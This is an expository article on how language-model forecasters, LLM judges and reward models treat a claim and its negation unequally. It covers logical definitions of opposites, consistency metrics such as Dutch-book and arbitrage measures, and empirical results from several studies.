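# Unequal treatment of a claim and its negation by language models, LLM judges and reward models

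## Claims, their opposites, and what models say about them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. People now use such models to forecast events, to grade other models' output and to stand in for human preferences during training. All of these uses assume that a model's answers about a claim and its opposite are consistent, but often they are not. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns a probability of 0.5 to Trump winning the US presidency and, when asked separately, 0.7 to someone else winning. These probabilities add up to 1.2, although the two outcomes cannot both happen.

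The mistake is visible before anyone knows who will win. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general method for testing models on questions whose answers nobody can yet check. When two questions have a known logical relation, their true answers must fit it, so a model whose answers don't fit is wrong about at least one. The check doesn't show which one. The 0.5 for Trump may have been a good forecast and the 0.7 for the field a poor one, or both may have been poor.

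The method depends, though, on how the two sentences are related. Many sentences that sound like opposites can both be false, and a few can both be true, so a model that treats such a pair unequally may be answering correctly. The evidence is therefore hard to interpret without a definition of "opposite" and some idea of what sort of answer each kind of system produces.

### Forecasters, judges and reward models

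A forecasting language model takes a question about the future and returns a number between 0 and 1. In tests by Paleka and colleagues, each question has a title, a body that explains how the answer will be decided, and a date when the question "resolves" Yes or No. The model sees only the title and the body. The researchers send a question and its negation in separate queries, so the model cannot see one answer while giving the other.

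An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade, classify or compare texts. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges paired yes-or-no questions: whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic, whether an answer is truthful and whether it is not truthful. The judge reasons step by step, then writes a one-sentence rationale followed by "Yes" or "No", and only that last word counts as its answer.

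A reward model does not answer questions at all. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe how developers make one. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a network on many such picks to turn a prompt and a response into a single number, and then use that number in place of human raters when they fine-tune a chat model. The usual recipe, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, treats the chance that people prefer response A to response B as

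$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Only the difference enters. Add ten points to every response to a given prompt and every prediction stays as it was. A score of 4 is therefore neither high nor low on its own, and the scores under two different prompts need not share a zero.

Elicitation is the procedure used to get an answer from a model, and the same model can look consistent under one procedure and inconsistent under another. The simplest procedure is to ask for a percentage. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) ask the model how confident it is that a statement is correct, with 0% for definitely invalid and 100% for definitely valid, and average five replies. They also calculate a percentage from the model's token probabilities. A language model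 writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write. In one of their examples, the token "95" has probability 0.803, "90" has 0.179 and three other numbers account for the rest, which gives a weighted average of about 94.

A researcher can also ask a model whether a statement is true or false and read off the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". Some probability always goes to other words, so the usual figure is $p(\text{True}) / (p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False}))$. With 0.6 on "True" and 0.2 on "False", the result is 0.75. This division makes the figures for the two words sum to one within a single prompt, but it doesn't ensure that the "True" figures for a claim and its opposite sum to one, which is the property in question.

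Another measure comes from sampling repeated answers. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, put moral dilemmas to 16 models, collect 30 answers to each wording and take the share that agree. This share measures how much the answer varies, not the model's confidence. A model that assigns rain a 70% probability can reasonably answer "yes" to "Is rain likely?" all 30 times. A single yes-or-no verdict, or a choice between two texts, doesn't record degree, so it reveals flat contradictions but makes small leanings hard to detect.

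Answers in different forms can rarely be compared directly. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that scores and pairwise judgments do not automatically share a scale, so they ask for every answer in dollars. Without a common unit, the answers for a claim and its negation have to take the same form.

### Complements, contraries and words that merely sound opposed

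Two statements are complements when exactly one of them is true, whatever the facts turn out to be. Logicians call them contradictories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) gives "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting". The definition has two halves: the statements cannot both be true, and they cannot both be false. Together the halves give the rule of complementarity. All the possibilities have a total probability of 1, and the possibilities that make $A$ true and those that make its complement $A^c$ true do not overlap and leave nothing out, so

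$$P(A) + P(A^c) = 1.$$

Contraries cannot both be true but can both be false. "He is happy" and "He is sad" are contraries, since he may be neither. "Every man is just" and "No man is just" are also contraries, though people sometimes mistake the second for the negation of the first, which is "Not every man is just". "Some Greeks are bald" and "Some Greeks aren't bald" are subcontraries, which can both be true but cannot both be false. A coherent model can therefore reject both claims in a pair of contraries, or accept both in a pair of subcontraries, but not the reverse.

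| Relation | Both true? | Both false? | Coherent probabilities | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | impossible | impossible | sum to exactly 1 | fault | fault |
| Contraries | impossible | possible | sum to 1 or less | fault | permissible |
| Subcontraries | possible | impossible | sum to 1 or more | permissible | fault |

For contraries, the shortfall below 1 is simply the probability that neither statement holds.

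Two statements that use antonyms can both be false. Lukewarm water is neither hot nor cold, and a notice about parking is neither "toxic" nor "wholesome", so a judge that answers "no" to both questions about the notice has made no mistake. Hwang and colleagues use "toxic" and "non-toxic", exactly one of which applies to any text. Because "toxic" is a vague word, it may be uncertain where the line between them is. A judge can draw it anywhere, and each text will still fall on one side as long as the judge uses the same line for both questions.

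Aristotle noticed that two opposite claims with no middle ground between them can both be false when their subject does not exist. Every living person is either sick or well, but on Aristotle's view, if Socrates does not exist, "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well" are both false, while "Socrates is not sick" is true. A similar problem arises when a judge is given an empty dataset field, which is neither a grammatically correct sentence nor an incorrect one. A plain "not" is a safer way to negate a claim than a prefix or an antonym, though "not" has other uses in English. Someone who says "That's not a car, it's a Volkswagen" is not denying that the Volkswagen is a car.

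In one of their four tasks, Hwang and colleagues use "avoids" instead of a plain negation. To find out whether a response helps with a prohibited goal, they ask the judge whether it provides concrete, actionable guidance, and then whether it avoids such guidance. If "avoid" just means "not provide", exactly one answer should be "yes". But "avoid" often suggests a deliberate choice, and an off-topic reply neither provides the guidance nor deliberately avoids it. Answering "yes" to both questions is therefore a fault on either reading, while answering "no" to both is a fault only on the first. The judge's rationale can help in the second case. In one example they print, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered "no" to both questions about a response on stealing from a charity. Its reasons conflict on either reading: the response was too vague to provide guidance, yet it failed to avoid giving guidance because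 it described a specific tactic.

*AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation sway LLM judges, uses a looser pair. It changes "Is this code production-ready?" to "Should this code be rejected?" in order to separate a leaning towards the word "no" from a leaning towards rejection. The pair suits that purpose, but as a test of consistency it would wrongly fail many careful reviewers, because a reviewer who wants two lines fixed first will answer "no" to both questions.

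A reversed choice changes the direction of a comparison, from "Which summary is better?" to "Which summary is worse?" In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) expect a model that picks A as better to pick B as worse, a pattern they call negation invariance. Their formal set-up allows only two relations between a pair of items, A over B or B over A. Because this rules out ties, the relations are complements, and picking A both times is a fault. If ties are allowed, the relations are contraries, and a model that finds two summaries equally good but has to name one can name A both times without contradicting itself. A habit of naming whichever summary comes first, across hundreds of pairs, would be a different bias, which Liu and colleagues measure separately by swapping the order of the items without changing the question. The reversal test doesn't work with three or more items,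 because knowing which of five essays is best tells you almost nothing about which is worst.

### Hard cases

Fluri and colleagues ask "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" and, separately, whether the share will be less than or equal to half. The Senate has 100 seats, so exactly 50 women is possible, and "or equal to" covers that case. The two probabilities must therefore sum to one, allowing for a little noise. Without those words, the pair would be contraries, and a forecaster could give 0.15 to more than half, 0.8 to less than half and 0.05 to an even split.

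Elkins and Chun build their dilemmas on the pair "They should" and "They should not", and note that the two statements are strictly contraries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), an entry on the logic of duty and permission, gives the traditional division of acts into obligatory, optional and impermissible. An act is optional when neither doing it nor refraining from it is obligatory. Someone who regards donating a kidney as optional therefore rejects both "She should donate" and "She should not donate". This is easy to miss in English because "should not" sounds like a denial of "should" but usually expresses a duty to refrain. The negation of "She should donate" is "It is not the case that she should donate", which does not forbid her from donating.

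Rejecting both statements is therefore permissible. Accepting both is a fault, at least if duties never conflict, but the encyclopedia entry considers that principle contestable. If moral tragedy is possible, accepting both might be defensible. Models rarely took the middle position in the moral-dilemma audit. Of the 198 labels that human coders assigned, one was for a judgement that the act was permissible.

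**Questions that may be void.** A forecasting question and its negation may not be true opposites because of their resolution rules. An example from Paleka and colleagues asks about a Russian crewed mission to the Moon before 2030, and its rules resolve the question No if the evidence is ambiguous. If the negated question copies that clause, ambiguous evidence resolves both questions No, which makes them contraries. To keep them complements, the negated question has to resolve Yes when the evidence is ambiguous. Another example has the title "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its rules accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. If the negation is written from the title alone, a landing in June 2030 resolves both questions Yes. Paleka and colleagues use a further LLM check to discard pairs whose rules do not negate each other.

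Some questions can also end without an answer. A forecast of the space industry's revenue, given a Democratic majority in the House of Representatives, is void if there is no such majority, and the researchers then give it a score of zero, whatever the forecast was. Such a forecast is sensibly read as the probability of Yes if the condition holds, so the probabilities of the question and its negation still sum to one. If the prompt instead asks how likely the question is to resolve Yes, a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a void can coherently give 0.6 for the question and 0.3 for its negation.

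The negation of a conditional question must also keep the condition. "Given a Democratic majority, will revenue exceed $1 trillion?" and "Given no Democratic majority, will revenue exceed $1 trillion?" are not negations of each other, because a probability of 0.8 for both is coherent if control of the House doesn't affect revenue.

The rule applies to statements about the future even if they are not yet true or false, an old worry that Aristotle illustrated with a sea battle tomorrow. A forecaster estimates how things will have turned out by a date, and by then the battle either has happened or has not. Forecasts that change their own outcome are a bigger problem. If a published forecast of a bank run can start one, and a published forecast of calm can prevent one, then a high probability for each, given on separate occasions, might be accurate both times. Fluri and colleagues concede that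 their method does not fit such cases as it stands.

**"Best thing ever" and "worst thing ever."** Christian and colleagues score one-word responses to a prompt about the greatest thing ever and to a matching prompt about the worst. "Love is the greatest thing ever" and "Love is the worst thing ever" are contraries, meaning they can't both be true but can both be false. Most things are neither the greatest nor the worst, so a low score for "stapler" under both prompts is correct. Comparing a word's raw scores under the two different prompts also proves nothing, because the scores have no common zero.

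Rankings are a better basis for comparison. A reward model that ranks "love" above "torture" when asked for the worst thing ever has the order backwards. But we shouldn't expect the ranking to reverse completely between the "best" and "worst" prompts. A stray comma is a bad answer to both, and a slur may score low on both because developers train reward models to mark down offensive text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses several adjectives on each side ("best", "greatest" and "most good" against "worst", "most terrible" and "most bad"), which helps avoid mistaking a quirk of one word for a difference between positive and negative prompts.

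A stricter test is to give the reward model a yes-or-no question and its complement, and score "Yes" and "No" as responses to each. If "Yes" outscores "No" on the original question, "No" should outscore "Yes" on the complement. Each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, where scores can be meaningfully compared.

For a task about granting bail, Fluri and colleagues distinguish three possible replies: YES, NO and UNDECIDED. A model that abstains on both a claim and its complement does not contradict itself. If it abstains on only one, its assertions still don't conflict, but it treats the two unequally, because its answer to one determines the answer to the other. These cases should be counted separately.

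The problem is worse when the format doesn't allow abstention. If a researcher records everything other than "agree" as "disagree", a model that abstains on both a claim and its negation is recorded as rejecting both. Elkins and Chun found that agree-or-disagree formats hide abstention and hedging, and that an LLM judge similarly forced abstentions into verdicts for or against. A model can also avoid taking a side when it answers in percentages. Paleka and colleagues observe that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything always passes the negation check, even though its forecasts are worthless.

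### A test for a pair

Unequal answers count as evidence against a model once the pair of prompts has passed four checks.

1. Only the direction of the question changes. The facts supplied, the date, the standard, the order of any items and the form of the answer stay the same.
2. Nobody can describe a situation in which both statements are true, or one in which both are false. The search has to include the dull situations: a tie, an exact half, a missing subject, a void question. If such a situation exists, the pair can still be useful, but only the combination of answers that remains impossible counts as a fault.
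3. The format leaves room for what a coherent respondent might want to say, abstention included, and the researcher treats a number as a probability only if the prompt asked for one.
4. The mismatch is larger than the one that comes from repeating the identical prompt. Hwang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini three times on each item with the same wording and got disagreement 0.8% of the time, against 5.69% when they reversed the wording. Where answers vary from run to run, it is their averages that have to agree, as Ford and colleagues stress, and not every single call.

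Strictly, the Trump questions fail the second check, because nobody would be elected if the authorities cancelled the election. The two claims are therefore contraries, so a forecaster could coherently give 0.5 to Trump and 0.45 to someone else, but not 0.5 and 0.7, which add up to more than 1.

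## Measuring the gap between the two answers

Suppose a model gives a claim $P$ a probability of 0.7 and, in a separate query, gives its complement a probability of 0.5. The simplest measure of the mismatch is the sum error,

$$F(P) + F(\neg P) - 1,$$

where $F$ is the probability the model states and $\neg P$ is the complement. Here it is 0.2. A positive sum error means that the two answers contain too much probability in total, and a negative one means too little. Freedman and Toni use this measure, with some allowance for noise.

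A larger set of questions can sometimes show which of the two answers is off. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used texts to which exactly one of three labels applies. They asked about each label twice, once as "the label is X" and once as "the label is not X". Because one label in three is right, coherent answers must average 1/3 on the plain questions and 2/3 on the negated ones. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, had an average sum error of 0.054, and 0.047 of that came from the plain questions. Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model that wrote out its probabilities, had the same average sum error, but 0.046 of it came from the negated questions.

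### Betting against the answers

A bettor can profit from the mismatch. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays one dollar when its statement is true, the $P$ ticket costs 70 cents and the $\neg P$ ticket costs 50 cents. The bettor sells the model one of each for 1.20 dollars and later pays out exactly one dollar, because exactly one of the statements is true. A set of bets that guarantees a profit, here 20 cents, is called a Dutch book. If the two prices added up to less than a dollar, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

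Trading twice as many tickets would double the profit, so the measure needs a limit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) caps the total stake at one unit, where the stake on a ticket is the amount it can pay out, not its price. Two one-dollar tickets make a stake of two dollars, so a guaranteed profit of $0.20 is 0.1 per unit staked. For a single pair, the guaranteed profit per unit staked is always half the absolute sum error.

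The general formula covers any number of related statements:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i \,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of statement $i$, $b_i$ is the stake on it (negative for a ticket sold), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the statement is true in outcome $j$ and 0 if it is false. The minimum is the bettor's payoff in the worst outcome, and the maximum is taken over bets to make that payoff as large as possible. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. In the example, the best bets are $-\tfrac12$ on each statement. They earn $-0.15 + 0.25 = 0.1$ if $P$ is true and $0.35 - 0.25 = 0.1$ if it is false.

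Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the two answers coherent. Lowering 0.7 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.4 does so, and any adjustment that works must change at least one of the numbers by 0.1 or more.

The linear program is most useful when there are more than two statements. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a stock's return landing in two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to its landing in either. Checking each statement against its negation could miss this inconsistency, because each of those pairs might still sum to one. Buying the first two tickets and selling the third, with a third of the stake on each, guarantees a profit of about 0.011.

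Under a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a set of stated probabilities is free of Dutch books if and only if some probability distribution agrees with all of them (Andrews 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). A model that scores zero therefore cannot fail any other coherence test on the same answers. But the program looks for the most profitable bets, so on a list of unrelated pairs it returns the profit from the worst pair, not the average. Adding questions can raise the score but never lower it. Comparing models therefore requires using the same list of questions, and measuring the typical gap requires scoring each pair separately.

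### When prices react to the bets

Paleka and colleagues limit the bettor in a different way, by letting prices move with each trade. Their imaginary bookmaker pays a bettor who moves the price of a statement from $p_0$ to $p'$ a reward of $\log p' - \log p_0$ if the statement turns out true, and $\log(1-p') - \log(1-p_0)$ if it turns out false. The bettor moves the price of $P$ from 0.7 to some $p$ and the price of $\neg P$ from 0.5 to $1-p$, and earns

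$$2\log p - \log 0.7 - \log 0.5 \quad \text{if } P \text{ is true},$$
$$2\log (1-p) - \log 0.3 - \log 0.5 \quad \text{if } P \text{ is false}.$$

Raising $p$ increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. That happens at $p \approx 0.60$, which Paleka and colleagues call the arbitraged probability, and the profit there is about 0.043. In general the profit, their arbitrage violation, is

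$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{F(P)\,(1-F(\neg P))} + \sqrt{(1-F(P))\,F(\neg P)}\right).$$

Unlike the sum error, this measure penalises a mismatch more when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues compare the pair 0.5 and 0.6 with the pair 0.89 and 0.01. The sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.1, but the second pair is arguably much worse, because 0.89 implies an 11% chance that the claim is false while 0.01 implies a 1% chance. The violation is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

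Paleka and colleagues count a pair as failing when its violation reaches 0.01. For probabilities near the middle, this happens when the two add up to about 110%. In that range, the violation grows roughly with the square of the sum error, so doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the violation. The average violation therefore depends heavily on a few pairs with large errors, and two models with the same average sum error can have quite different average violations.

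### Evidence and agreement on the log-odds scale

None of these measures separates what a model makes of the claim from its readiness to say yes. Log-odds do, under one assumption. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is zero at 0.5 and has equal and opposite values for complementary probabilities: 0.85 for 0.7 and −0.85 for 0.3. Let $x$ be the log-odds of the answer about $P$ and $y$ the log-odds of the answer about $\neg P$, and define

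$$E = \frac{x-y}{2}, \qquad B = \frac{x+y}{2},$$

so that $x = B + E$ and $y = B - E$. Evidence for $P$, measured by $E$, raises one answer and lowers the other by the same amount. $B$ raises both, so it measures agreement bias, or a tendency to reject if it is negative. The assumption is that the bias adds the same amount to both log-odds.

In the example $x$ is 0.85 and $y$ is 0, so $E$ and $B$ are both 0.42. They are equal only because one of the answers is 0.5. Turning $E$ back into a probability gives $1/(1+e^{-0.42})$, or about 0.60, which is also the bettor's number. The two match because setting the bettor's two profits equal gives $2\log(p/(1-p)) = x - y$, so the log-odds of the arbitraged probability are exactly $E$.

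| Answers for $P$ and $\neg P$ | Sum error | Betting profit | Arbitrage violation | $E$ | $B$ | Probability implied by $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | +0.20 | 0.10 | 0.043 | 0.42 | +0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | +0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 3.34 | −1.25 | 0.97 |

The split also explains why a biased model can look consistent. With $B$ fixed at 0.42, the sum error is 0.21 when $E$ is 0 (no evidence either way), but only 0.015 when $E$ is 4. A test made up of claims to which the model assigns probabilities near 0 or 1 will therefore barely show the bias.

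Huang (2026) encountered this problem with moral dilemmas in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Huang first measured each model's stance with numerical ratings, then fitted a curve to its yes-or-no answers, letting the curve shift with the wording. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, showed almost no average effect of wording even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, so it was robust to wording. Gemini 3 Flash also showed a small average effect, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and its fitted curves had large shifts in opposite directions.

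For reward models, the split needs no conversion, because under the Bradley–Terry formula the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No" is already the log-odds that people prefer "Yes". If "Yes" scores 3 points higher than "No" on a question and 1 point higher on its complement, $E$ is 1 and the pull towards "Yes" is 2.

The log-odds scale magnifies small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to its log-odds, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 have no finite log-odds. Researchers therefore replace extreme answers with a fixed limit, and the choice of limit affects the result. Li and colleagues found that Qwen's average $|x+y|$, with probabilities read from its first token, exceeded Jev's by 1.74 when they used limits of 0.01 and 0.99, and by 1.24 when they used 0.05 and 0.95.

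### Agreement bias or ignored negation

A positive $B$ in a single pair doesn't prove that the model is biased towards agreement. Suppose the model has no such bias and would give $P$ a probability of 0.7, but overlooks the word "not" half the time. It would then answer 0.7 for the complement in half of its replies and 0.3 in the other half, for an average of 0.5. These are the same two answers as in the example. The two explanations imply different probabilities for $P$ once the fault is removed, 0.60 if the cause is agreement bias and 0.70 if it is ignored negation.

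Many pairs can separate the explanations, as long as the claims range from unlikely to likely. If $y$ is plotted against $x$ with one point per pair, a constant agreement bias puts the points on the line $y = 2B - x$, which has a slope of −1 and sits higher when the bias is stronger. If the model ignores every negation, it gives the same answer to a claim and its negation, so the points lie on $y = x$, with a slope of +1. The plot then can't reveal an agreement bias, because the bias changes both answers equally and only shifts the points along the same line. A single pair gives one point, which isn't enough to determine the slope.

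Slopes between −1 and +1 are harder to interpret. A model that ignores "not" for some claims and accounts for it for others produces points along two crossing lines, and a regression through all the points gives a slope that describes neither. Looking at the plot before fitting a line helps reveal this pattern.

Noise flattens the slope too. Random error in $x$ spreads the points sideways, which shrinks the fitted slope by the factor

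$$\frac{\text{variance of the true } x}{\text{variance of the true } x + \text{variance of the noise}}.$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true values, it changes a slope of −1 to −0.8 and also shifts the intercept. For a coherent model and a set of mostly likely claims, $x$ might average 1 and $y$ might average −1. A slope of −0.8 then gives an intercept of −0.2, which looks like a slight tendency to reject. The average of $B$ is still zero, so it is a safer measure of the bias than the intercept. Measuring the variance of the noise from repeated answers to the same prompts makes it possible to correct the slope.

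Repetition won't help if the agreement bias varies from claim to claim. Such a bias moves $x$ and $y$ in the same direction by an amount that differs between claims, which also flattens the slope and resembles partly ignored negation. Rewording the negation without "not" can distinguish the two. Li and colleagues did this by asking about the complement of each label as "the label is either Y or Z". If ignored negation were the whole problem, this wording would fix it. But when they read the probabilities from Qwen's first token, its answers about the complement averaged 0.17 too low with "not" and 0.23 too low without it.

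### Gaps that come from noise

Random variation produces a gap even without systematic error. Suppose a forecaster's answers average 0.6 for a claim and 0.4 for its complement, but each answer is independently 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low with equal chance. The sum error is then +0.1 a quarter of the time, −0.1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The average sum error is zero, but the average absolute sum error is 0.05, and testing more claims doesn't reduce it.

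Collecting more answers per claim reduces the noise. If a researcher asks each question 25 times and averages the replies before taking the absolute value, the gap in this example falls to about 0.01. Averaging the signed errors over many claims also cancels noise, but it can cancel real faults too. A model that is 0.2 too high on half the pairs and 0.2 too low on the other half has a signed average of zero. The probabilities that Qwen wrote out had an average absolute gap of 0.122 but a signed average of only 0.054, which means that much of the mismatch varied in size or direction from pair to pair.

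Li and colleagues estimate how large a gap noise alone would produce. They ask Jev every question twice, add up the two answers for each pair in each round, and divide the absolute difference between the two totals by $\sqrt{2}$, because a difference between two noisy totals varies more than one total does. For the imaginary forecaster, this method gives 0.053 on average, close to the correct 0.05. For Jev it gives 0.013, far below the measured gap of 0.064. Subtracting 0.013 from 0.064 would be wrong because noise can narrow a real gap as well as widen it. When Li and colleagues averaged Jev's two rounds, the gap fell only to 0.063.

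Paleka and colleagues also have a measure that assumes a level of noise instead of estimating it. They imagine a forecaster that runs 400 simulations of the future and reports how often each event occurs. For a pair of answers $p$ and $q$, they calculate

$$\frac{|p+q-1|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)+q(1-q)+0.001}}$$

and fail the pair if the result exceeds 0.129, a limit that such a forecaster would pass about 99% of the time. The example scores 0.29 and fails. This gives every model the same allowance, whether its own answers are steady or erratic.

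Repeating a prompt also captures only one kind of noise, the variation between runs. Andrews and Sarkar put each question to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B five times, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, so averaging barely improved the model's coherence. A model that answers consistently across runs may still change its answer when the question is harmlessly reworded. Jev's answers to the two wordings of the complement, "not X" and "either Y or Z", differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its gap between a claim and its negation. A study can attribute a gap to reversing the question only if it also tests paraphrases that keep the question's direction, which Li and colleagues did not do.

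### Yes-or-no answers

Verdicts on a single pair have no sum error, but the results for many pairs can be put in a two-by-two table, where each letter is the share of pairs in that cell.

| | "Yes" to $\neg P$ | "No" to $\neg P$ |
|---|---|---|
| **"Yes" to $P$** | accepts both ($a$) | consistent ($b$) |
| **"No" to $P$** | consistent ($c$) | rejects both ($d$) |

Hwang and colleagues define inconsistency as $a + d$ and agreement bias as the share of "yes" among all answers, minus one half. This bias equals $(a-d)/2$, which is half the sum error with the rates of "yes" in place of probabilities. A judge that accepts both statements in 10% of pairs and rejects both in another 10% has no agreement bias, but its inconsistency is 20%.

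Li and colleagues counted any probability above 0.5 as a "yes". Qwen's first-token answers were "no" to both statements in 196 of 480 pairs and "yes" to both in only 4, which gives an inconsistency of 42% and an agreement bias of −20 percentage points. This test ignores how far each probability is from 0.5, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45 pass although they add up to 1.35, while 0.51 and 0.51 fail.

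Noise alone can make a judge's answers inconsistent. A judge that says "yes" to $P$ in 70% of runs and "yes" to $\neg P$ in 30% has no bias, but if the runs are independent, 42% of its answer pairs will be inconsistent. Two runs of the same question would also disagree 42% of the time, so negating the claim adds no inconsistency beyond the noise.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests judges for several kinds of bias and counts only changed verdicts beyond those expected by chance. For a judge that nearly always repeats its verdicts, even a handful of changes is statistically significant, so the study also sets a minimum size for a bias. The median LLM judge from 2026 is biased in 6 of 12 tests when the minimum is 2 extra changes per 100 verdicts, and in 3 when it is 10.

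The table cannot show whether a judge favours the word "yes", the option printed first (often "yes") or the affirmative verdict. Huang separates these by reversing the order of the options and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, had a bias of −0.03 towards "yes" once the order was balanced. With neutral labels, it had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. A bias towards affirming and a bias against the word "yes" can cancel out in the ordinary table.

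### Coherent answers without knowledge

The forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes the negation check and gets a perfect score on all the measures of probability, since no bettor can profit from its answers and both $E$ and $B$ are zero. Its constant answers would be visible on the plot, where every point falls on the same spot and no slope can be fitted. But a forecaster that picks a random probability for each claim and assigns one minus that probability to the complement would pass the plot test, since all its points lie on a line of slope −1.

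A larger set of questions doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues point out that a model could satisfy all of their checks by answering 1/3 to every plain question about a label and 2/3 to every question about its complement, whatever the text says. Coherent forecasts can also be confident and absurd, like Andrews and Sarkar's example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. Finding out whether the answers carry any information requires comparing them with outcomes or correct labels. Li and colleagues made that comparison for Jev, and the label it rated most probable was correct for 63.8% of the texts, compared with a third for random guessing.

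## Forecasts of an event and of its complement

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, gave compatible forecasts for a question and its negation. They used 175 such pairs from Autocast, a collection of forecasting questions, and excluded questions that resolved before 2025 because the models might have seen the answers in training. The models reasoned step by step, and each forecast was the median of several runs. The two probabilities in a pair should add up to 1. GPT-3.5-turbo's totals were off by 0.34 on average, and by more than 0.2 in 52.6% of pairs. GPT-4's were off by 0.10 on average, and by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs.

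### Reversed questions and reworded ones

Fluri and colleagues also tested paraphrases, which show how much of a mismatch comes from rewording alone. Paleka and colleagues did too when they tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2024. For each kind of check, they used 200 sets of questions based on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 300 based on news articles. They published the fullest results for o1-mini, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

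| Forecaster | What counts as a failure | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | mismatch above 0.2 | 52.6% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 | mismatch above 0.2 | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| o1-mini, forecasting sites | arbitrage violation of 0.01 or more | 58% | 56% |
| o1-mini, news articles | arbitrage violation of 0.01 or more | 52% | 53% |

GPT-3.5-turbo had far more negation failures than paraphrase failures, even though Fluri and colleagues took the largest difference among several paraphrases, which inflates the paraphrase figures. GPT-4 showed no such excess of negation failures.

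For o1-mini, the negation and paraphrase columns are almost equal. An agreement bias or a tendency to overlook "not" would raise only the negation column, so neither can explain much of the mismatch. The model's forecasts seem to have been unstable under any rewording, and perhaps under repetition. The average violation on negation was also large, at 0.07 for the first set of questions and 0.08 for the second. Answering 0.63 to both a question and its negation would give a violation of 0.07.

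### Other ways of asking

Freedman and Toni used claims about history and science whose truth is uncertain, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o wrote the claims and their complements, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They asked seven models for the probability of each claim and, separately, of its complement. The table gives the share of pairs whose total differed from 100% by more than 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. GPT-4o answered 100 pairs and the other models 400.

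| Model | More than 5 | More than 10 | More than 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 96.5% | 94.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 92.2% | 83.2% | 78.8% |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 87.0% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 85.0% | 76.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.0% | 59.0% | 46.0% |
| Gemma (7B) | 81.8% | 66.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.6% | 52.9% | 44.6% |

More elaborate methods hardly helped. In one, the model reasoned step by step. In another, it wrote six arguments for and against the claim and rated their strength, and a formula combined the ratings. Averaged over the seven models, the share of pairs off by more than 10 points was 72.1% with the plain question, 72.7% with step-by-step reasoning and 71.1% with arguments. Calculating the percentage from token probabilities worked only for the two OpenAI models. With that method, the share was 54.9% for GPT-4o mini and 58.0% for GPT-4o.

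These were small or old models, and Freedman and Toni compressed the five open ones to save computing power, which may have made them worse. How the probabilities were elicited mattered more for the newer Qwen3.8-27B. *Beyond Calibration* reports that its average gap between complements was 0.293 when probabilities were read from the first token and 0.122 when the model wrote them out.

### An error that complements cannot reveal

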